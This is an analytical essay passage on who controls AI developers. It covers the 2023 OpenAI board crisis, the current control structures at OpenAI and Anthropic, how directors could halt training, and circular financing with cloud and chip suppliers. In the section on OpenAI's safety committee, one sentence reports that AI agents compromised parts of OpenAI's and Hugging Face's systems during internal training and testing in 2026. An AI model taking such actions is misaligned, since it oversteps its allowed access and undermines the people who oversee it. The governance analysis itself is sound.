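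Microsoft's most effective move was its offer to hire OpenAI's staff. Nadella said he wanted to keep them from scattering to competitors. Toner testified that his offer "significantly increased the credibility" of their threat to leave together. Siegler, citing The Information, reports that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, had told Nadella and Altman that paying employees for their equity would take $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's share. The lower figure averages more than $30 million for each of 770 employees, though some surely held far more than others.

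The offer also reduced what the board could gain by holding out. Toner had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission of making sure advanced AI benefits everyone. Fortune (2023) reported in December that she still defended this view. Murati texted Altman during the weekend that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". It would be very hard to threaten a board that shared Toner's view with the loss of its company.

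But if the staff moved to Microsoft, Altman would still lead much the same people in much the same work, with no nonprofit board above him. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Holding out might therefore have destroyed OpenAI without stopping anything that worried the directors. Toner said that the offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the mission. In terms of the 27-agency example, the offer increased the losses from the board's order and reduced the harm the order would prevent.

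### Why the board lost

One explanation is that OpenAI depended so heavily on its staff and on Microsoft that the board was bound to lose. Sutskever's reversal supports this. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports that he testified that he voted to reinstate Altman because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called it "a Hail Mary". He also said in his deposition that he had not been worried about losing his own equity. If that is true, the threat to the company was enough to change the vote of a director who had wanted Altman dismissed.

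"Inevitable" is too strong, though, because several people could have acted differently. Nadella could have stayed neutral, and employees would then have had to look for jobs separately. They would have found them, since Salesforce's chief executive publicly offered to match their pay, but hundreds of departures to different companies are slower and harder to arrange than one joint move. Anthropic might have found a way around its practical obstacles. Murati might have told her colleagues that she shared some of the board's concerns.

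A second explanation is that the board prepared poorly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the directors' inexperience in board matters. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. His memo relied heavily on what Murati had told him, and it had not occurred to him to speak to several of the people whose treatment it described. As far as he knew, the other directors had not spoken to them either.

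This left the board with little it could show people. By Saturday, Lightcap was telling staff that the dismissal came from a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices. The board had given no serious reason to employees who might have accepted one, while Altman and Brockman were reportedly phoning them to describe "an evil coup".

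The directors could have had an outside law firm question witnesses before they acted, but this happened only after the dismissal, when Taylor and Summers hired WilmerHale to investigate it. They could also have suspended Altman during an inquiry, which would have been easier to defend and to reverse than a permanent removal. But Sutskever feared that Altman would defeat any move he heard about, and the speed with which Altman organised his return suggests that this fear had some basis. Any executive or investor whom the board consulted might have warned him. Secrecy reduced that risk, but it left the directors with almost no allies after the vote.

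Fuller reasons might not have been enough either. The best evidence is Murati, who texted Altman on Sunday night that the directors had walked her through "all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. She had supplied much of the material herself, yet hers was the first signature on the letter. Ordinary employees had heard far less, so some of them might have reacted differently if told the same reasons.

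Alternatively, the board may have lost simply because employees wanted Altman back. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of them had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. In their letter, employees called the directors incapable of overseeing OpenAI and rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast to be safe. They do not sound reluctant. On this view, the board, like Emerson's dean, gave an order that the rest of the group would not support.

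The signatures are weaker evidence of loyalty than their number suggests. People with a lot of money at stake had reason to sign whatever they thought of Altman. Some were reluctant to make the move they were threatening, and several current and former employees called it a bluff, according to a Business Insider report relayed by Wccftech. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed only because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety, according to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms. Not signing must also have been uncomfortable once most colleagues had signed.

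So employees could have signed the same letter out of some mix of loyalty, financial interest and worry about safety. The board could not tell these motives apart, and it had no safe way to test the threat to leave. If it had waited to see who left, it might have found out only after losing the company.

Dependence probably explains why the directors could not ignore the threat, and their poor preparation helps to explain why it grew from a handful of resignations on Friday to nearly the whole staff on Monday. With a completed share sale, a credible inquiry and Murati's support, they might have kept Altman out, though many researchers might have left as a result. The case shows that legal independence from investors is not enough to protect a board's decisions. OpenAI's directors had as much independence as a company's designers could reasonably provide, but investors and staff could still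 harm what the directors were supposed to look after.

The staff defeated an order that removed a popular leader, put an employee payout at risk and came with almost no explanation. They would not necessarily defeat other orders. An order to delay a model by three months, for example, would leave employees with their jobs, their chief executive and most of their equity, so fewer of them would have a reason to leave. OpenAI also had fewer than 800 employees and a rich partner willing to hire all of them, an offer few other workforces have had.

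### Could staff use the same threat to slow AI down?

Employees who think their company is taking too many risks could also threaten to leave. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that researchers have more power over the technology than most people assume. This is essentially Emerson's point about scarcity. An AI technologist told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has since grown, but leading researchers still receive $5 million or more a year, and a company cannot quickly train replacements for people whose doctorates took years.

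The commentary notes that staff at AI companies have already opposed military contracts, asked regulators to investigate their own employer and written open letters calling for better whistleblower protection. It suggests that they could go further by organising to elect a representative to the company's board, form a works council that executives must consult, or insist on particular safety procedures before a release. An employee representative on OpenAI's board in 2023 could at least have told the other directors that the staff would not be indifferent.

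These proposals would give staff a regular way to object before a crisis, but a threat to leave might not work as well for restraining a company as it did for bringing Altman back. In 2023, most employees had a financial interest in their demand, since Altman's return was also the best way to rescue the share sale. Slowing a profitable product would probably reduce the value of their shares. The demand was also simple, and everyone could see whether the board had met it. Colleagues who agree that a model is dangerous may disagree about which tests it must pass or how long a delay should last.

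The effect of a resignation also depends on where the researcher goes. Researchers who leave a company because it is moving too fast can hurt that company, but if they join a competitor, they may speed up its work. If they leave the field altogether, they give up their pay and influence, and less worried people may take their places. The Brookings commentary accepts much of this, saying that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, that executives control the enormous training budgets, and that others, often with similar ideas, replace those who resign.

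Later events at OpenAI partly support these doubts. Sutskever left in May 2024, and the company soon disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to keep very powerful AI under control. Late that year, OpenAI told Campbell that it was also dissolving her team, which prepared for the risks of more advanced systems. She testified that about half of its members left the company instead of taking other jobs there. Their departures did not bring the team back. Both teams were small, and the company had already decided to do without their work, so stopping work gave them little leverage. The people who train and run the models could interrupt the business within days.

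A staff threat meant to make a developer more cautious would therefore probably need support from those people and a specific demand, such as an outside safety test before one particular release. Refusing to work on that release would work better than resigning, because it would not hand a rival any staff. Coordination across companies would also help, and the Brookings commentary suggests that employees could develop shared standards for the industry. If researchers at several developers jointly refused the same kind of work, their employers would gain little by recruiting from one another. Staff would have less leverage if AI systems took over more of the research.

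## How control over OpenAI and Anthropic is arranged now

OpenAI's nonprofit still appoints the company's directors, although a restructuring in October 2025 changed much of the rest. Control of Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, is split between a trust that elects most of the board and seven founders who hold most of the other votes. On the day of the listing, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who can say no when a company's commercial interests conflict with its mission. The answer differs between the two companies, and at both, whether an objection can block a decision depends on who raises it.

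### OpenAI's foundation appoints every director

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its nonprofit parent became the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI put the foundation's stake at about 26 per cent, Microsoft's at roughly 27 per cent, and the combined stake of employees and other investors at 47 per cent. Later fundraising has presumably reduced these percentages. The foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

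Control is separate from these stakes. The foundation appoints every director of the company and can remove any of them at any time, while Microsoft appoints none. Investors gained ordinary shares without the old structure's cap on their profits, so they have more to lose than before if the directors slow the company down.

Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities' assets. Their attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring if OpenAI met several conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can attend meetings of the company's board but cannot be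 a member of it. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before it significantly changes its governance.

The committee therefore has a stop authority, meaning the power of a named person or body to halt a training run, a release or a running system. Its explicit power is to halt releases. That power would not have stopped the agents that compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems in 2026, because they did so during internal training and testing.

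The foundation's independence from the company is also limited. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The conditions gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors who were not on the company's board. Those two could raise objections, but most of the directors supervising the company can still be members of its board.

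The foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI's share price. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, and it plans to fund its charitable work from that stake. A long halt could leave it with much less to spend on curing diseases, for example. Besides the risk of destroying the company, which the old nonprofit's directors also faced, the foundation's directors have to consider how a smaller fall in its value would affect their budget.

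Musk sued to reverse the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The new structure survived, but the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The two attorneys general are now probably the outsiders best placed to enforce the conditions, if they choose to.

OpenAI may also go public. On the day of the restructuring, Altman called a listing the most likely path because of how much capital the company would need. A listing alone would not remove the foundation's right to appoint directors, but shareholders would see the share price fall within minutes of an unpopular decision.

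### Anthropic's trust and its founders

During OpenAI's crisis in 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He said it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic had already set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company, who would gradually gain the right to select most of its directors.

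The trust has since gained that right. It holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It can also remove those four. The trust generally has no vote on other matters and no claim on Anthropic's profits, so unlike OpenAI's foundation, it does not get richer when the company grows.

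But the trust cannot order Anthropic to halt. It doesn't set the company's strategy or run its daily business, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes that it cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. To force a halt or his dismissal against the board's wishes, the trust would have to replace directors until a majority agreed with it. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can block a release without replacing anyone.

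In late October the trust had four trustees and one empty seat, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, who joined in June; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. The trustees' careers seem to support his view, and a trust that cannot judge a technical warning has to rely on someone at Anthropic to explain it. Aghion and Tirole describe this problem, in which a superior knows less than her subordinate.

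The founders' special vote came later than the trust. Anthropic's first draft of its prospectus contained no founder share, and a later draft added one, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the result, which has five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of votes in total |
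| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of votes, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose |
| T | The trust | The election and removal of a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Only Classes A and N carry a financial interest in the company. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, and each had a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, The Tech Portal reports. Neither can use those shares to vote against a director.

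The seven founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, so any four of them control it. Amodei needs three of the others to agree with him. Benjamin Mann, an early employee, has no part in this vote, though he is often called a co-founder, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Each founder also has about 1.6 per cent of the total vote from their own Class A shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven vote the same way, they have about 61 per cent.

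The share's weight adjusts when Anthropic issues new stock, so raising money does not dilute it. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A votes, subject to a quorum, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Ordinary shareholders therefore decide when the founders deadlock. This might happen if one founder left and the other six divided equally over a merger that would make investors a lot of money but weaken Anthropic's safety work. The founders' vote would then give no protection from investors, even though three founders opposed the merger.

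### How founders and employees can overrule the trust

The trust has never been completely secure. In the original design, a supermajority of stockholders could check the trustees, and the required majority grew over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It grew because the company would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an outside reading of a charter from before the listing, concluded instead that the company could not take away the trust's powers as long as its special shares existed, though the writer found this hard to believe.

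Under the 2026 structure, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, according to Mowshowitz. The employees' Class E shares exist only for limited matters like this. The strength of this check depends on how large a majority it requires and how quickly the founders and staff could arrange a vote. The trust's directors would have time to act and explain themselves if the process took six months, but if it took a week, they would be in much the same position as OpenAI's board in 2023.

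Employees suit this role in some ways because they know the technology and the managers better than shareholders do, and they might be the first to notice if the trustees were behaving foolishly. Anthropic's staff could also oppose the trust without leaving their jobs, whereas OpenAI's staff could defeat the board in 2023 only by threatening a mass resignation that could have wrecked the company. But this also makes opposition easier, because an employee who would hesitate to resign over a delayed model might readily vote against the people who delayed it.

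The arrangement ends if most of the founders leave. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins once the number of founders in their company has been below three for 90 consecutive days. When the transition ends, Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing. Even if five founders left on the same day, the two who remained would keep the special vote for nearly 18 months. The arrangement has no fixed expiry date, but some other events, such as the dissolution of the founders' company, can also end it.

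After the sunset, Class A shareholders would decide general matters and elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The trust would keep its own seats if its share was still in place. Anthropic would also divide the board into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Companies once used this structure to slow down hostile takeovers. Until the sunset, the trust is most exposed to the people who run the company. It would probably be stronger afterward, since the employees' special shares would disappear along with the founders'.

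### Who could reverse a halt?

Suppose a majority of directors at each company ordered a six-month halt to training a new model because they thought it was dangerous, and management, staff and investors all opposed them. The formal ways to reverse the order would be these:

| Who wants to reverse it | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The directors themselves | Yes, by a new board vote, possibly within hours | Yes, in the same way |
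| The body that appoints them | The foundation can replace any director at any time | The trust can replace the four directors it elects |
| Founders | No special vote | They can replace only the other three directors on their own |
| Founders and employees together | No special vote | They can overrule the trust |
| Outside investors | No power to choose directors | Too few votes to defeat the founders |

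At OpenAI, the foundation could dismiss the directors and appoint others who would lift the halt. This would require only a decision by the foundation's own board, so it could happen very quickly. But if the two boards still had mostly the same members, the directors who had voted for the halt could usually block their own removal. Altman would have one vote on each board. So on paper, a united OpenAI board could keep the halt in force against everyone else, much as the old board could have refused to take Altman back.

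At Anthropic, the result depends on which directors want the halt. If the trust's four directors vote for it and the other three vote against, the founders gain nothing by replacing those three, who already agree with them. The trust could lift the halt by removing one or more of its own directors, but it has no financial reason to. With one seat on the trust empty, its members could also split two to two.

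The founders would therefore need the employees' support. In this example both groups oppose the halt, so together they can overrule the trust. Anthropic's directors could therefore keep a halt in force against investors, and probably against the founders alone, but not against the founders and employees together. OpenAI's directors have more formal protection from their own management than Anthropic's do.

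Anthropic's investors could challenge a halt in court. Delaware law lets shareholders with 2 per cent of a public benefit corporation, or $2 million worth of shares if it is listed, sue over whether the directors balanced the required interests. Courts defer to directors who were well informed and had no personal interest in the decision, so a carefully documented halt would be hard to overturn. A lawsuit would also probably take months, so a six-month halt might be nearly over before the court ruled. People outside the company cannot bring this kind of lawsuit, even if they think a model endangers them.

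We can't tell from these arrangements whether the directors would hold firm. OpenAI's directors reinstated Altman in 2023 because the company was about to lose its staff, though nobody had outvoted them. Staff at both companies could still threaten to leave. A short halt would give them less reason to go than Altman's dismissal did, but a long one might drive away researchers who wanted to work on the best models.

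Anthropic's listing has changed what its employees could lose. Most existing holders cannot sell all their shares for up to 180 days, although The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day. Unlike OpenAI's employees in 2023, they do not depend on a single group of buyers. But if the board ordered a halt during the lock-up, the price of their remaining shares could fall while they were unable to sell, which might anger them.

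Management could also resist a board's order without reversing it. The board has to act through executives, who decide which projects the order covers, and they might describe a training run as a small experiment or take weeks to wind it down. OpenAI's directors could ask their committee chair, who attends board meetings but isn't an executive, to check whether this was happening. According to KSL, Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Either committee would need engineers willing to tell it what was actually running.

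The founders' share is best at protecting a halt that managers themselves want. If Anthropic's founders delayed a model and investors objected, the investors could not vote out the directors chosen by the founders or the trust. Those directors would have to explain the delay, but they could hold out as long as the company had enough money and staff.

### Should founders have this much control?

The main argument for founder control is that somebody has to be able to refuse investors. If managers give up profits for safety, ordinary shareholders can nominate their own board candidates or support a takeover. Anthropic warns in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests in the short, medium or long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Investors who buy shares after reading that warning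 have less reason to complain about such decisions.

Founders also have good reason to settle who controls the company before going public. Cloudflare's founders tried to strengthen their control seven years after their company went public and ended up in court, The Legal 500 reports. Special voting shares have also become common. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg takes from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

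These returns are weak evidence that founder control works. Founders of the most promising companies can demand special voting rights because investors are so keen to buy, and those companies might have done just as well without such rights. The figures also measure only shareholders' returns, so a company that made its investors rich by releasing a dangerous product early would count as a success.

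The case against founder control is that nobody outside can correct the founders if they are wrong. Meta, which owns Facebook, is a useful comparison because Mark Zuckerberg alone controls a majority of its votes. For years Meta resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to The Straits Times. Investors sometimes want a company to be more careful than its founder does. They may notice a danger that the founder would rather ignore, perhaps because they expect to pay for it later.

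SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, also concentrated power in one person, Musk. Anthropic's structure is better than either in two respects, because no single founder can control the Class F vote and the founders cannot elect most of the board. If Amodei became reckless, four of the other founders could use the Class F vote against him, and the trust's directors could dismiss him.

It is harder to say how much the other founders would restrain him. The seven left OpenAI together, some have known one another for more than a decade, and two are brother and sister, so they may share the same blind spots. Their trust in one another can help them make difficult decisions quickly, but it also makes them less likely than strangers to remove a colleague. Daniela Amodei also chairs the board and sits on the committee that nominates directors, under an exemption from Nasdaq's usual rules.

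The founders also have a financial interest, as each holds roughly 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge may reduce the temptation to put money before safety but doesn't remove it, because a founder who hopes to fund medical research with the shares has an unselfish reason to want a high price.

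Anthropic's founders cannot lose an election, but the company could still run short of cash. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and it would owe that money even during a halt.

Nobody can yet know how the founders would use their control in a serious conflict. In a message on the day of the listing, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Investors cannot force the founders to keep or break this promise. Mowshowitz thinks that the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that the company will not slow the general pace of development unless the rest of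 the industry does too. He and Amodei could both be right, since Anthropic might delay a model that had failed its own safety tests and still refuse to fall behind its rivals for any other reason.

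## Investors, cloud providers and chip makers

Anthropic's outside investors cannot outvote its founders, but several of them also sell it the chips and cloud capacity it runs on. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the three companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026). Suppliers like these can influence a developer without holding votes, and they have a lot to lose if it slows down.

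### How money returns to the supplier that invested it

In circular financing, a supplier gives a customer money and the customer spends it on the supplier's products. Amazon's dealings with Anthropic work roughly like this:

1. Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon invested $8.0 billion through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.
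2. Anthropic committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud between May 2026 and April 2036. If it uses less, it must pay the difference.
3. Amazon supplies the computing capacity, some of it with its own Trainium chips, and receives Anthropic's payments as revenue.
4. As Amazon delivers that capacity, a credit line opens to Anthropic, which can then borrow more.
5. Anthropic uses the capacity to develop and sell Claude, partly through Amazon's own marketplace. If Anthropic grows, Amazon's stake gains value.

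Most of what Anthropic owes Amazon has to come from customers and other investors. Amazon also has an option to invest up to $5 billion more, and UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), a summary of a Fortune article, mentions $15 billion in potential financing from Amazon. Even if these sums do not overlap and Amazon pays all of them, the total of $28 billion would cover only about a quarter of what Anthropic owes it.

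Other loops involve more companies. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia announced a combined $15 billion investment in Anthropic, which committed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft's cloud, Azure, according to Patria.cz's *Šéf Anthropicu*. That capacity runs on Nvidia's processors, so part of what Anthropic pays Microsoft goes to Nvidia. OpenAI has comparable deals. When it restructured in October 2025, it agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services from Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders. A month earlier, Nvidia had signed a non-binding letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems.

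The staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, studied three of these partnerships in a January 2025 report: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. The cloud companies also gained rights to share in revenue and, to varying degrees, to be consulted or to be an exclusive supplier. The staff worried that such deals could make switching cloud providers more expensive for the developers, give cloud companies sensitive information about a competitor, and leave other developers short of computing power and engineers. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

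Anthropic's arrangement with Broadcom, which produces Google's specialised AI chips (TPUs), is the most directly circular, because Broadcom can end up lending Anthropic the money that Anthropic pays it. Anthropic leases TPU equipment from Broadcom and can issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom to cover the lease payments, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). The interest rate is 9 per cent. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 per cent and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85 per cent of the market price.

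Suppliers have long lent to their own customers, which works as long as somebody eventually pays for the final product. Anthropic's customers brought in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, while all its computing and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). But the five largest deals with stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything, more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at its second-quarter pace. The loops are therefore more a bet on how much demand will grow than a sign that today's demand is fake.

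Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic raised about $141 billion before its public listing and had spent little of it. The company does not rely heavily on any one customer, and about 250 customers each pay it at least $10 million a year. A slowdown that a few customers disliked would not ruin it, but one that made Claude noticeably worse than its rivals might.

### Why reports of Anthropic's commitments differ

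Computing capacity takes a long time to build, so a developer has to order it well before knowing how much it can sell. Amodei has described the problem as a choice between buying too few servers to run the company's models and buying so many that the company goes bankrupt. Anthropic says it bought its early-2026 capacity about 12 to 18 months in advance.

A compute commitment is a long-term contract to buy or lease chips, data centres or cloud capacity. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, put Anthropic's future leases at $417 billion, while other reports on the same company give totals of more than $800 billion. The figures cover different contracts:

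| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Leases of computing capacity and infrastructure that start in 2026 or 2027 | Hoffman and colleagues, UA.News |
| At least $518 billion | Planned spending with six partners, from a confidential September draft | CNA |
| $782–807 billion | The deals named in the public filing of 26 October, adding minimums, maximums and estimates together | Tom's Hardware |
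| $895.4 billion | Commitments through 2045, from the amended filing | UA.News |

The $417 billion seems to leave out cloud contracts, in which Anthropic buys a service instead of leasing particular equipment. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft add about $269 billion, for a total of $686 billion. Anthropic has also reserved $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, which brings the total to between $811 billion and $836 billion, close to the larger reports. This reconciliation is rough because some contracts may appear in more than one category.

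The amended filing gives an even higher figure, which probably excludes the reserved capacity. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, and separately lists another $150 billion to $175 billion with no fixed price. The increase presumably comes from deals that Anthropic did not describe in the first public filing or signed later. Anthropic left the total blank in that filing, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating outside estimates of up to $807 billion as fixed liabilities.

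The amount Anthropic would owe during a halt matters more here than the total. In the September draft, about 80 per cent of the $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. By contrast, Anthropic will be able to leave its contracts with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. About half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030, so the amount that could put pressure on a board in any one year is far smaller than the total, though still very large.

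### Who depends on whom in each pair

A supplier that has invested in a customer can hurt that customer by withdrawing, but it also hurts itself. The judgments in the last column are rough because they depend heavily on how quickly each side could find a replacement.

| Pair | What the developer or customer would lose | What the supplier would lose | Who depends more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Amazon | Computing capacity and a major sales channel | At least $110 billion in sales, and much of a stake worth over $100 billion | Anthropic at first, nearly equal over several years |
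| Anthropic and Google | The same, plus access to TPUs | At least $114.5 billion in sales, and a similar stake | Anthropic at first, nearly equal over several years |
| Anthropic and Broadcom | Equipment under leases worth $161.2 billion | The rent, and possibly tens of billions in guarantees | Nearly equal |
| Anthropic and SpaceX | Capacity priced at about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | That income, unless it finds another use for the chips | Probably Anthropic while computing is scarce |
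| OpenAI and Microsoft | Computing capacity and a sales channel | $250 billion in sales, and much of its stake | Nearly equal |
| Cursor and OpenAI | Models behind about 5 per cent of user traffic | One large customer | Neither very much |

Nvidia's position is different because it sells to the whole industry. Any one developer needs advanced processors more than Nvidia needs that developer, although Anthropic can also use chips from Amazon, Google and AMD. Anthropic has built software that distributes its work among all four companies' chips, which should make a failed supplier quicker to replace. But the software would not create spare capacity, and Anthropic says customers already want more computing than it can supply.

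Broadcom's guarantees show how a supplier can become dependent on its customer. In a $63 billion deal announced on 26 October, several banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover the difference between 72.5 per cent of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $10 billion, Broadcom would pay $19 billion, leaving a loss of $11 billion. Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion, so it has a strong interest in keeping Anthropic in business.

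A contract that neither side can cancel also protects the developer. According to CNA, neither Broadcom nor Anthropic can end their leases unless one of them defaults, so Broadcom could not switch to a customer that paid more. The SpaceX contracts are easier for Anthropic to leave, but they give it less security. Once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, SpaceX can also leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceX owns xAI, a rival developer that could use the processors.

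Anthropic is trying to depend less on its competitors through a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which it leases computing equipment itself while other companies provide the buildings and power. This gives Amazon, Google and Microsoft less control over its computing capacity. But it also commits Anthropic to more fixed lease payments, which makes the company more dependent on revenue growth.

### Cursor and Windsurf: what happens when a developer cuts off a customer

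Developers can also cut off other companies. Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers use several companies' AI models. SpaceX bought it for $60 billion in August 2026, and two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI did not trust Musk's companies to follow its terms. At the trial earlier that year, Musk had admitted that xAI used OpenAI's models to train its own. OpenAI offered Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed, but refused to supply any new models in the meantime.

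Cursor did not rely heavily on OpenAI. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models handled about 5 per cent of user traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Programmers could still reach those models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts, or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, so most users affected by the cut-off would have had a replacement within minutes. Truell said that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Other customers may now keep a second supplier ready.

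Windsurf, a smaller coding tool, had much less time to react. Anthropic restricted its access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf (AI Central, *Access Revoked*). Windsurf's chief executive said he had received less than five days' notice. Windsurf lost much of its access because of a possible purchase that OpenAI never completed. In August 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude after finding that OpenAI staff had used it for internal comparisons before a major launch.

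Anthropic treated Cursor differently from Windsurf. On the day OpenAI announced its cut-off, Anthropic promised to keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor, even though SpaceX develops competing models. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown as "excited" about what Cursor would do at SpaceX. Brown may simply have seen a chance to win business from OpenAI. But Anthropic had been signing contracts for SpaceX's computing capacity since May, which gave it a good reason not to offend Cursor's new owner, whereas Windsurf's prospective owner supplied nothing that Anthropic needed.

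In all these cases the supplier had the formal authority to stop serving a customer and used it quickly. The motives were distrust and competition, so the cases are weak evidence about whether developers would cut off a customer for public safety. They do show that a company that relies on a single model could realistically lose access to it, especially if one of the supplier's rivals might buy the company.

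### How contracts with creditors outlast the people who sign them

Robert Moses built many of New York's bridges, highways and parks without winning an election. Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974) explains how he used contracts to protect his position. Moses ran the Triborough Bridge Authority, a public corporation that borrowed money to build bridges and repaid it from tolls. Such authorities were supposed to dissolve once they had paid for their projects. Moses drafted legislation that let his authority issue new bonds to replace old ones, so it never had to pay off its debt and dissolve. He also wrote its powers into covenants, its binding promises to bondholders.

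The American Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts, so a mayor or governor who wanted to take powers away from Moses faced a legal fight with the bondholders. The legislature could no longer freely change the authority it had created.

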